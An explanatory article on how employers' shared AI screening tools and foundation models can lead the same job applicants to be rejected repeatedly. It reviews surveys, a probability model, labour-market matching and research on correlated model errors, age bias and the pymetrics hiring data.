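# Shared AI hiring screens, repeated rejection and the matching of workers to jobs

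## Screening job applicants and matching workers to jobs

Screening is the first stage of hiring, in which an employer decides which applications a person will consider further. Large employers do much of it with software, which they usually buy from outside vendors. Several of these vendors build on language models from the same few AI companies. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms. One applicant's rejections at different employers can then have a common cause. Screening also affects whom employers hire, how many people they hire and how long people look for work.

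### From application to offer

*Key findings*, from Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a typical case in which a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles in its yearly recruitment drive for apprentices and graduates. Applicants to such a scheme may first answer a few yes-or-no questions, which recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether they have the legal right to work in the country or hold a required qualification. A fixed rule, with no machine learning, automatically rejects anyone who gives a wrong answer.

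Employers usually apply statistical models next. Software may score the CV, the written answers, how the applicant plays a set of behavioural games, or what they said in a recorded interview. The ICO found that employers mostly used such tools early, before applicants had any direct contact with a person, and for jobs that attract very many applicants or jobs for beginners, whose CVs hold little to compare. A recruiter then opens some of the files, managers interview a smaller group, and the company makes offers, which applicants accept or decline. If 10,000 people apply for 100 roles, 99% will not get one under any method, and the screen largely determines who they are.

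Screening products show recruiters different things. The payroll company ADP compares an applicant's experience, past job titles and skills with the job description and combines the three scores into a rating, from "excellent match" to "low match". According to ADP's *Profile Relevance FAQ’s* (2026), there is no cut-off and employers can see every application. Employers using Ashby, another vendor, write their own criteria, and a language model marks whether each résumé meets them. A reviewer then advances or rejects the applicant. Ramirez, in *Manage inbound application volume with AI-Assisted Application Review*, reports that Ashby's head of talent got through 1,500 applications in six hours this way, or about 14 seconds each.

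In both designs a person formally makes the rejection, but a low rating can still amount to a rejection if nobody reaches the bottom of the list or the reviewer simply follows the label. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concluded that many employers using these tools are probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, some without realising it. Its evidence came from just over 30 employers that volunteered to talk, so it shows that the practice exists but cannot reliably show how common it is.

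### What employers share

Two employers' screening decisions are most closely linked when both use the same model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses hiring data from the vendor pymetrics that include 42 models, each used by more than one company. An applicant whose game results fell short under one of these models at one company would also fall short at any other company using it. A language-model product can link employers more loosely. Employ's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes a tool, available in three recruiting systems (JazzHR, Lever and Jobvite), that uses only the résumé and the job description to judge whether an applicant fits the job, yes or no. Employers that turn it on share the model and the instructions, and only the job description differs between them. Two companies with nearly identical adverts should therefore expect nearly identical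 answers about the same applicant, even if they use different recruiting systems and don't know that they share a tool.

A vendor can also train a different model for each client. These models may weigh an applicant's traits differently, but they often start from the same measurements and method, so their results can agree more often than those of separate evaluations would. How much they agree depends on how much each employer contributes. An employer that writes its own criteria, as with Ashby, has more room to choose differently from its competitors than one that accepts a vendor's general notion of a good candidate.

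The least visible link between hiring tools is through foundation models, large models trained on broad data that vendors adapt to many products. ADP's rating uses an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can measure how similar a résumé is to a job description. Workable lists OpenAI and Microsoft Azure as suppliers of AI processing and says it may use Google's Gemini to read CVs. Greenhouse lists OpenAI and Anthropic. HireVue has listed Anthropic's Claude for two of its products. iCIMS trains models on its own recruiting data but uses an OpenAI model for its generative features. An employer that switched between these competing vendors for a second opinion might get the same underlying model.

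A supplier's name on such a list does not show whether its model scores applicants or drafts emails, and Greenhouse uses its language models for internal support as well as for product features. An employer's own notice sometimes gives more detail. The software consultancy 8th Light tells candidates that Greenhouse and its subcontractors, which may include OpenAI, process their applications, that the results help to group candidates for review, and that a trained recruiter reads every application. Few outsiders can find out this much, and even the employer may not know which model is in use. Employ, for example, does not normally notify customers when it replaces one language model with another.

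Algorithmic monoculture originally meant that decision-makers use exactly the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the definition to similar systems. They hypothesized that systems with shared components, such as training data or a foundation model, tend to fail the same people. Their experiments supported this for shared training data but gave mixed results for shared foundation models. A common supplier is therefore a reason to measure whether employers reject the same applicants, but does not establish that they do.

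### How common AI screening is, and who supplies it

Estimates of adoption vary widely, mainly because surveys differ in their questions and respondents. SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed recent figures for the United States. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025. The data are unweighted, and SHRM gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Of the respondents' organisations, 39% used AI in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Because large employers are more likely to use AI and receive a large share of all applications, the chance that a given application meets an AI tool is probably higher than the share of employers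 that use one.

Surveys of individual hiring managers find much higher rates of AI use. Resume Genius (2026), which sells résumé tools, reports that 87% of 1,500 American hiring managers and team members use AI somewhere in recruitment and that 58% use it to screen résumés. A manager who pastes a résumé into a chatbot counts as a user in this survey, even if the employer has not adopted any AI tools. The figures in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) fall in between. Of the 1,725 people surveyed for that hiring experiment, 36.3% used AI for human-resources work at least weekly and 26.2% never did.

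Surveys disagree widely about how often software rejects applicants before a person sees them, which is the question that matters most for shared rejection. In a national survey covered in WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before human review. In the survey covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (2026), 6% said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and another 19% said that it screens some out under rules set by people. Differences in wording are unlikely to explain all of that gap, and neither figure deserves much weight. In Europe, 20.0% of businesses used AI for any purpose in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, which puts an upper limit on the share that could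 have used it to reject applicants.

In a 2021 Harvard Business School survey, more than 90% of employers used software to filter or rank candidates, but this included simple filters on credentials or years of experience. HireVue said in May 2023 that its clients included over 60% of the Fortune 100.

The best recent evidence on concentration concerns applicant tracking systems, the databases in which employers receive and sort applications. Jobscan's *Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report* (2026) examined the careers pages of the Fortune 500 in June 2026 and detected a tracking system at 97.4% of them. Workday served just over 40% of the list and SuccessFactors 12%, so two of these companies picked at random have a roughly 18% chance of both using Workday or both using SuccessFactors. In Jobscan's wider sample of some 13,000 companies, which goes back to 2016, the shares are more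 even: Greenhouse has 19.0%, Workday 17.5%, Lever 15.6% and iCIMS 14.4%. These figures measure the use of tracking systems, not of screening models. Two Workday customers may screen by different methods, and a Lever customer and a JazzHR customer may both have switched on the same screening model, Talent Fit. There is no public count of how many employers use each screening model.

### The arithmetic of repeated rejection

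A small model shows why even a modest amount of sharing matters to applicants. Let each employer reject an applicant with probability *r*, and let a person apply to *k* employers. A share *s* of applicants get one common decision that holds everywhere. The rest get a fresh, independent decision from each employer. Someone in the common group fails everywhere with probability *r*, and someone in the independent group with probability *r*^*k*, so the overall chance of *k* rejections out of *k* is

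*s*·*r* + (1 − *s*)·*r*^*k*.

With *r* = 0.5, the formula gives these rates of total rejection:

| Applications | No sharing (*s* = 0) | One in five (*s* = 0.2) | Full sharing (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 15% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 50% |

Every employer rejects half its applicants in every cell, and applicants who send four applications get two rejections on average. Sharing changes only how those rejections are distributed among applicants. When *s* is 0.2, sharing raises the share of applicants who pass all four screens from 6.25% to 15%, matching the increase in the share who fail all four.

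Researchers call it systemic rejection when a person is rejected from every position they applied for, and they call the rate in the no-sharing column the independence baseline. This baseline represents a polyculture, in which employers evaluate applicants by different methods and, in the usual formal models, make independent errors. A rate above the baseline is a sign of outcome homogenization, which means that the same people get the same result from many systems more often than they would if decisions were independent. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues measure it by dividing the observed rate by the expected rate. For four applications, this ratio is 2.4 when *s* is 0.2 and 8 under full sharing.

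This result comes partly from the model's all-or-nothing assumption. In the formula, *s* equals the correlation between any two employers' decisions, but the same correlation can arise without that assumption. Suppose that each applicant has a personal chance of rejection, equal at all employers, and that these chances cluster around one half, following a Beta(2,2) distribution. The correlation is again 0.2. The chance of being rejected by every employer is then 14.3% after four applications, almost as before, but it drops to 3.8% after ten and keeps falling. Whether continuing to apply eventually helps therefore depends on whether some applicants are certain to be rejected everywhere or are only more likely to be rejected.

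Repeated rejections can also exceed the baseline without anyone making a mistake, because employers with similar needs will turn down some of the same people for good reasons, as they did when managers read every CV. A more troubling possible cause is correlated errors, in which several evaluators misjudge the same applicants more often than they would by chance. Rejection counts alone are not enough to distinguish between these causes.

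Systemic rejection is also different from exclusion from employment, which means ending up without any job. Suppose 100 applicants all apply to the same four employers, and each employer has ten openings and screens out half the applicants. If the employers share one screen, 50 people fail everywhere and the 40 jobs go to people among the other 50. If the screens are independent, only about six people fail everywhere, but there are still only 40 jobs. Either way, 60 people end up without a job, provided that employers keep making offers until they fill their posts. The common screen affects who those 60 can be, because the 50 people it rejects have no chance of a job with any of the four employers.

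### Hires, match quality and the length of search

In a real labour market employers do not always fill their posts, and economists summarise how well the process works with a matching function, an equation that gives the number of hires from the numbers of people looking and of jobs open. A common form is

*M* = *A*·*U*^*a*·*V*^(1−*a*),

where *M* is hires in a month, *U* the number of job seekers, *V* the number of vacancies and *a* a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly hires respond to each side. The factor *A* is matching efficiency: how many hires result from given numbers of seekers and vacancies. Dividing by *U* gives the job-finding rate, *M*/*U* = *A*·(*V*/*U*)^(1−*a*), the chance that a typical seeker finds work that month. With 100 seekers, 64 vacancies, *a* = 0.5 and *A* = 0.5, employers make 40 hires and the rate is 40%. If *A* falls by a tenth while *U* and *V* stay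 put, hires drop to 36.

Economists infer *A* from the part of hiring that the numbers of seekers and vacancies don't explain, so it can reflect many different things. Angelis and Bramoullé (2026) call it match efficacy. In *The Matching Function*, they derive the function from individual applications and offers. In a simple case of their model, *U* applicants each apply to all *V* vacancies, and each vacancy goes to its best applicant, with quality drawn independently for every vacancy. An applicant's chance of getting at least one offer is then 1 − (1 − 1/*U*)^*V*. For 100 applicants and 100 vacancies this is about 63%, because some people receive several offers and others none. If all 100 employers instead ranked applicants identically, every offer would go to the same person. That extreme result also requires the model's simplifying assumption that employers never turn to their second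 choice after a refusal. Real employers do, but the example still shows how a common evaluation could lower *A* with no change in the numbers of workers or jobs.

The matching function counts all hires equally, however well each person suits the job. Match quality, meaning how productive or suitable workers are in the jobs they get, needs separate evidence and can move in the opposite direction from the number of hires. A more accurate screen might improve matches while employers fill fewer posts, and a less accurate one might quickly fill every post with unsuitable people.

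Employers' figures are a poor guide to how long people search for work. Companies told the ICO that automation had shortened their time to hire and improved retention, but time to hire measures how long a vacancy stays open, not how long anyone has been looking for work. In a stable market, the average search lasts *U*/*M* months, which is 2.5 in the example above. That average can stay the same while most people find work sooner and a minority, whom the same screen rejects month after month, search far longer.

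## Why different AI models reject the same applicants

Employers that use different AI models can still turn down the same people. This can happen because the models are accurate, since every good model should reject an applicant who lacks a skill that the job needs. It can also happen because several models make the same mistake, perhaps by treating an unusual job title as a sign of inexperience. Any remedy should distinguish between these cases, because making accurate models disagree would only give some employers a worse answer.

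Accurate models must agree most of the time, even if their errors are unrelated. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models on pairs of résumés in which one applicant had more of the relevant qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified applicant in 96% of pairs, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 90%. If one model is right in 96% of pairs and another in 90%, both are right in at least 86%, and both turn down the weaker applicant in those pairs. To detect shared errors, researchers have to restrict the comparison to the models' mistakes, or keep the applicant the same and change something that should not matter, such as the name or the software that wrote the cover letter.

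### Shared data and shared foundation models

The earliest explanation for shared error was that models make the same errors because they share components. *Picking on the Same Person*, by Bommasani and colleagues, tested this component-sharing hypothesis using *H*, the ratio of observed to expected systemic failure. In its experiments, *H* counted only wrong predictions, so agreement on correct answers did not raise it. When researchers apply the same ratio to rejections, it also reflects agreement that comes from the models being accurate.

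To test the effect of shared training data, the researchers trained models on German loan records and US census data for several tasks, such as predicting whether a person had a job or health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same sample of people or each on a separate sample from the same population. Using the same sample generally led to more shared failures. In the loan data, average error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so checking each model's accuracy separately would have missed the difference. In the census data, *H* was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed much of the shared failure.

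The tests of shared foundation models partly contradicted the hypothesis. The researchers adapted CLIP, an image model, to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, and compared the adapted models with ones trained from scratch on the same photographs. The models trained from scratch failed together more often. Bommasani and colleagues suspected that CLIP's much broader training had kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. Adding a small classifier to an unchanged CLIP produced more shared failures than retraining all of its parameters. RoBERTa, a language model, gave the same ordering, but the researchers could compare only gender groups because its text datasets had no individuals in common.

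This suggests that when two hiring vendors build on the same foundation model, how closely their screens agree may depend on how much each vendor retrains the model. The evidence is indirect, since these models were small by today's standards and none of them screened applicants.

### How often models make the same mistake

The later paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with no known parts in common also make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another leaderboard, run by Hugging Face. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions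 had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

On Helm, coming from the same company raised agreement between models by about 2 percentage points, but accuracy mattered much more. The regression predicts an increase of about 14 points for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, which hosts many variants of the same open models, a shared base architecture mattered more (7.6 points) than the same difference in accuracy (about 5). An employer that picks the best model from a competing company may therefore get less independence than the change of supplier suggests.

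Models may choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often one that looked attractive. Questions with only two possible answers avoid this problem because there is only one wrong answer to choose. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were right in 91–93% of cases, yet the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. At an error rate of about 8%, when one is wrong, another is wrong on the same item roughly 60% of the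 time. Adjusting for how hard the items were for weaker models barely changed the correlation among frontier models on this test.

Models with a higher error correlation can still share fewer errors in total if each model is wrong less often. The small open models in the same test were wrong 34% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20, so two of them would both be wrong on about 16% of items, compared with about 5% for two of the three frontier models. On a second test, however, the frontier models were wrong 29% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.60, so two of them would both be wrong on about 21% of items, compared with 19% for the small models. Hiring may be closer to the second test, since people often disagree about which applicant is better.

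Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairings themselves. They then subtracted their own rating from each model's. For typical models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65, and sharing a company made no clear difference. The figure probably overstates shared error, because mistakes in the human ratings look like mistakes shared by the models. If the researchers rated a résumé too high, every model would appear to have rated it too low.

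### A simulated market with 20 models

Kim and colleagues then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every employer used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random and independently, only 0.3% would get none. With 20 different language models, the share was about 20%, much lower than with a single model but far higher than chance would produce. Limiting employers to one company's models, or to each company's latest model, raised this share only slightly.

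Some of the remaining 20% had probably applied for the wrong job. The résumés came in equal numbers from three fields, which were general IT, web development, and consulting or finance, so about 40 of the 60 applicants for each vacancy came from outside its field. That 20% is only 12 people, and the models may have been right about all of them.

The researchers also ran a version in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, one at each employer. When all the employers used the same model, applicants who found a job got one they liked better, because the same people received many offers and could choose. But employers did worst in that case, since the applicants with the highest human ratings were less likely to be hired than under the other language-model arrangements. Employers did best when each used a company's latest model, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of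 models picked at random. Sending more applications also helped less under a single model. Applying to all 30 employers instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times as likely when employers ranked people at random.

### Ten models before and after post-training

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the stage of training at which models start to agree. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and give useful answers. The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models, each from a different developer, including Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral.

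For each of 76 occupations, most of which require a bachelor's degree, the researchers generated ten vacancies, each with two applicants, using job titles, skills and degrees from real online data. The model chose which of the two to interview. One applicant in each pair appeared in eight variants, which combined a distinctively Black or White name, a male or female name, and a graduation year that implied an age of 22–35 or 45–58. The researchers ran each variant 20 times, listing that applicant first in half the runs and second in the other half. This produced 121,600 decisions for each version of each model.

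Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person in fewer than half of the runs. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for post-trained ones. The researchers split the agreement between models into two parts. Residual correlation is the correlation between two models after each applicant's results are averaged over the eight variants, which largely removes the influence of name and age. It rose by 0.377 on average after post-training. Bias correlation, which measures whether models respond alike to changes of name and age, rose by only 0.092.

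The researchers conclude that most of the new agreement probably comes from better judgement of skills and experience. Their evidence is that measures of how well an applicant matched the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in post-trained models' decisions, up from 9.3% for base models. These measures record how closely the profile's wording matches the vacancy's. The applicants are artificial, so nobody knows how they would have done the job. If all ten models overrated people who repeat the advert's vocabulary, that shared mistake would also count towards the residual correlation.

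The 17.3% also doesn't measure how much of the agreement is error. Every comparison has a loser, so ten models in perfect agreement would exclude about half of the applicants, even if they were always right. Ten models that each chose at random, independently of the others, would exclude 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. The table covers the cases in between, assuming that one candidate in each pair is truly better, that all pairs are equally hard, and that the models' errors are independent.

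| How often each model picks the better candidate | Applicants rejected by at least nine of ten models |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 2.4% |
| 70% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 18.8% |
| 90% | 36.8% |
| 100% | 50% |

On these assumptions, an accuracy of about 67% would produce the base models' 5.6%, and 79% would produce the post-trained models' 17.3%. Better judgement could therefore explain the whole increase without any shared errors, and almost everyone excluded would then be the weaker candidate. But ten models would also produce 17.3% if they shared an irrelevant preference, such as one for famous universities, and followed it 79% of the time.

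The counting rule also lowers the base models' figure. A model that always chose whoever came first would pick each applicant in exactly half of the runs, so the rule would count nobody as rejected. Some of the rise may therefore mean only that post-trained models have consistent preferences between applicants. When the researchers instead asked for a rating of one applicant from 1 to 10, exclusion rates across the eight variants went from under 1% for base models to 47–55% for post-trained ones. Exclusion rose with both questions, but the size of the rise depends so much on the question and the cut-off that 17.3% cannot be used as an estimate for a real labour market.

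### Age, race and gender

The results on age are better evidence of shared bias, because the competing profiles stayed the same while the graduation year changed. Nine or more post-trained models rejected 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones. If these models had rejected older applicants at the same rate as younger ones, the overall rate would have been 14.5% instead of 17.3%.

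Post-training lowered older applicants' chances of being chosen, relative to younger ones, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Their relative chances fell in eight of the ten models and rose slightly in the other two, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and TII's Falcon H1. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to one of 10 points. In Olmo 3, whose developer has published intermediate versions, the gap grew from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, the step in which a model learns from example answers, and hardly changed in later steps. Supervised fine-tuning also brought the largest increase in the weight Olmo gave to qualifications. This suggests that developers may find it hard to keep the benefit and avoid the bias, though the evidence comes from a single model.

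Bone and colleagues write that post-training widened demographic inequality, which is true in percentage points but not as a ratio. Across the eight groups, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% for base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% for post-trained ones, so the ratio of the highest to the lowest fell from nearly three to less than two. It is also unclear what the models were reacting to, because the profiles list only one job title. An older applicant has therefore taken longer than a younger one to reach the same position, and a model may treat that as slow progress.

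For race and gender, the average shifts after post-training were small and came largely from a few unusual models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models from eight providers on pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. Each of the 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, and most of those tested for gender favoured women. Models from competing companies thus lean slightly in the same direction. Among the later models, the two names led to different decisions in only 2% to 15% of pairs, so most shared rejections have other causes.

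Bone and colleagues' models had between 14 and 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics processor. The models all received the same instructions and read short structured profiles instead of full résumés. Each applicant faced the same rival for the same vacancy ten times. Real employers have different jobs and different applicants, which should reduce agreement. The pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues analysed come from real employers, but the models that produced them score games.

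### AI-written applications

Many applicants now write with the same AI models that employers use for screening. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek then scored the applications. They ranked the candidates very similarly, with an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 between evaluators. However, the researchers chose 25 strong and 25 moderate matches for each job, and evaluators can agree more easily on such a mix than on similar applicants.

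The letters are a cleaner test of shared preferences, because each candidate had eleven versions that differed only in the writing. When the evaluators saw only the letter, their rankings of these versions had a correlation of 0.63. When they also saw the CV, it fell to 0.27. Above all, the evaluators favoured letters worded like the job advert. They ranked letters from two small models that run free on a laptop lower, so applicants without a paid service could be at a disadvantage with many employers at once.

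Pagan and colleagues estimated how many strong candidates would lose their place in the top 25 because of the tool used to write their letters. In the worst combination, where the strong candidates used one of the free models, Llama-3.1-8B, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, about 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates lost their place for this reason. About two of the 25 lost their place once the evaluators had read the letters even when everyone used the same tool, so the difference in tools roughly doubled the number.

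Some models also give higher scores to their own writing, so an applicant may do well with one employer's model and worse with another's. This can make employers' decisions less alike. When the models could see the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points higher on a ten-point scale than its average for the same candidate, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference.

People who write their résumés without AI may be rejected more consistently. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, write their own versions of 2,245 résumés from before generative AI became common. After controlling for quality, they found that most of the major models had a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own version over the human one. Comparisons between two models' versions gave mixed results. In simulated hiring for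 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

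## Repeated rejection in one vendor's hiring data

Experiments with language models can show that the models agree, but most of their applicants are artificial and nobody gets or loses a job. The best evidence on real applicants comes from pymetrics, a vendor that scores people on how they play short online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 pymetrics applications from 3,372,132 people between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications went to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, an average of 2,404 per position. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. Most of the positions were white-collar, but 13% of applications were for manual work moving goods.

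Each applicant had one ID across all employers, so the researchers could see whether the same person failed the screen at several companies. Data from a single employer cannot show this. pymetrics supplied the records voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block the findings.

### How pymetrics scored applicants

Applicants played 12 or 16 games, 12 of which were the same for every position. One game, in which they popped balloons, measured their willingness to take risks. Others measured traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. Software turned each person's play into a set of numbers, and the models used only those numbers, not the applicant's CV, name or race.

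pymetrics trained its models on each client's own staff. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the process, which they inspected in 2020 in an audit that pymetrics paid for. Typically, 50 to 100 employees who did the job well played the games, and the model learned to tell them apart from a sample of other players in the pymetrics database. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played more like the client's good employees than like other people. Whether it also predicted good work is a separate question. Wilson and colleagues did not examine it, and Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well anyone did the job.

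Scores ran from 0 to 1. The researchers followed the vendor's usual practice of treating a score above 0.5 as "recommend" and one below it as "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5. The researchers counted these as rejections because recruiters with thousands of applications are unlikely to look at applicants the software did not recommend. The data do not show what recruiters did with the recommendations or whom they hired. Some clients also saw the scores in three colours or five bands instead of two groups.

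pymetrics stored the game results and used them again whenever the same person applied for another pymetrics position within 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache would take that result to every such employer for most of a year. The clients' models also drew their comparison players from the same database, so any trait that sets the employees of large companies apart from other players would raise an applicant's score with many clients at once.

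Employers' use of identical models had only a small effect on repeated rejection. The 42 models that more than one employer used linked 142 pairs of employers, but very few people applied to both employers in a pair. In a random sample, an average of 1.23 different models screened each person, almost the same as the average of 1.24 applications per person in the full data. Most repeated rejections must therefore have come from different models rejecting the same person.

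### How often one person failed every screen

About 84% of applicants made only one pymetrics application, and the other 534,180 made two or more. Of the 35,712 who made exactly four, 10% got no recommendation. Of the 522 who made exactly ten, 4% (about 21 people) got none. These counts are by position, and someone may have applied for several positions at one company, so four rejections do not always come from four employers.

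The researchers compared these rates with an independence baseline that allows for the different rejection rates of different positions. If someone applied for three positions that recommend shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ of their applicants, the baseline chance of systemic rejection is

(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃).

The researchers then average this chance over everyone who made the same number of applications. People who applied only for demanding positions have a higher baseline, so high standards alone do not make the decisions look linked.

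If every position independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the baseline for systemic rejection would be about 3% after four applications and 0.02% after ten. These figures are approximate because positions reject applicants at different rates. The actual rate after four applications was 10%, more than three times the baseline. Among the 522 people with ten applications, independent decisions would usually produce no systemic rejections, but there were 21. Using each position's own rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues found that systemic rejection was significantly above the baseline at every number of applications.

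The two rates also hint at whether some applicants are certain to fail everywhere or only more likely to fail. If the excess at four applications came entirely from people who always get the same decision, about 7.5% of applicants would still have no recommendation after ten. If each person instead had their own chance of rejection, drawn from a beta distribution, the figure would be about 2.4%. The actual figure, 4%, lies between the two. This suggests that further applications help, though much less than they would if the decisions were independent. The evidence is weak because people who apply ten times may differ from those who apply four times.

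Applicants also choose when to stop applying. Someone who finds a job after two applications never joins the group with ten, while someone who keeps failing may. Unlucky people would therefore be overrepresented among those with long records even if the decisions were independent. This effect is probably small here, because most people who got a recommendation would still have been looking for work. For an average position with 2,404 applications, the screen would recommend about 1,400 people, and the employer would usually hire only a fraction of them.

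How much systemic rejection harms applicants depends on how strictly recruiters followed the software's recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which recruiters with fewer applications to read shortlisted 18% to 31% of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking. If pymetrics clients independently considered just 18% of the people the software had not recommended, the share of applicants whom no client considered would fall from 10% to 4.5% after four applications, and from 4% to about 0.5% after ten. The clients probably received too many applications to be that lenient, but even a little leniency would matter to someone who applied many times.

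The data also don't show how many of these rejections were mistakes, because the researchers had no outside measure of whether the applicants rejected everywhere could have done the jobs well.

### Simulating more applications

A pymetrics model always produces the same output from the same game results, so the researchers could find out how applicants would have done elsewhere. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run its models on them, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. The least successful person still got a recommendation from 52 models, or 11%.

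Nobody applies for hundreds of jobs in every field and city, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. They matched each person with the models they had applied to, plus every model that shared at least one applicant with those. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew random selections of different sizes from each person's set. It took 25 models to bring the share of people rejected by all of them below 0.1%. With independent decisions, ten would have been enough, as expected if each model rejects a little under half of applicants.

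Because the researchers chose the models at random, the results do not depend on when applicants stopped looking. But the selections are only loosely realistic, since one person who applied for both a warehouse job and a finance job would be enough to connect the two models. The simulation may therefore have some people apply for positions that would never suit them. Rejections from those positions would raise the number of applications needed, though they are weak evidence of the person's chances in a sensible search.

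The figure of 25 also describes applicants as a group, and some people would need many more applications. The person recommended by only 11% of the models would have about a 6% chance of failing all 25 models drawn at random from the 495, and would need about 60 applications to bring that chance below 0.1%. Only 19 of the 3.4 million applicants made 20 or more applications through pymetrics in four years, although they could also apply to employers that did not use it.

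These numbers cannot be used to estimate systemic rejection by language models that read résumés. Rejection under those tools could be lower, because applicants can rewrite a résumé for each job, whereas pymetrics kept their game results fixed for 330 days. It could also be higher, because some résumé tools give every employer the same model and instructions, while pymetrics trained models on each client's own staff.

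### The comparison with separate employers

A rate above the baseline shows that decisions are linked, but separate employers might also reject many of the same people. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues used the largest experiment on first-round hiring in the United States. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies between October 2019 and April 2021. They chose up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They sent four pairs of applications to each job, and in each pair one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They also randomly varied signals of sex, age, sexual orientation, gender identity and political leaning. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days.

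The experiment did not generally send an identical résumé to several jobs. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treated applications as coming from one person if they had the same first and last name and the same group signals, such as race, sex, age over 40, clubs and pronouns. They counted the lack of a callback as a rejection. The results were close to independence:

| Applications | Fictitious applicants | No callback from any job | Independence baseline |
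|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 1,070 | 41.6% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 318 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 124 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The two sets of rates did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.69). The researchers therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor.

The sample was large enough to show a strong link between employers' decisions. A correlation of 0.2 would have raised the share of applicants with two rejections out of two to about 61%. But the experiment removed most of what could have produced such a link. Real applicants differ in lasting ways, such as having ten years of experience or a long gap in their résumé, and recruiters at different companies tend to respond to these differences similarly. Each fictitious applicant in the comparison kept only a name and signals of group membership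 from one application to the next. Their addresses changed with the location of the job, and the experimenters had chosen the other details to make the résumés equally appealing.

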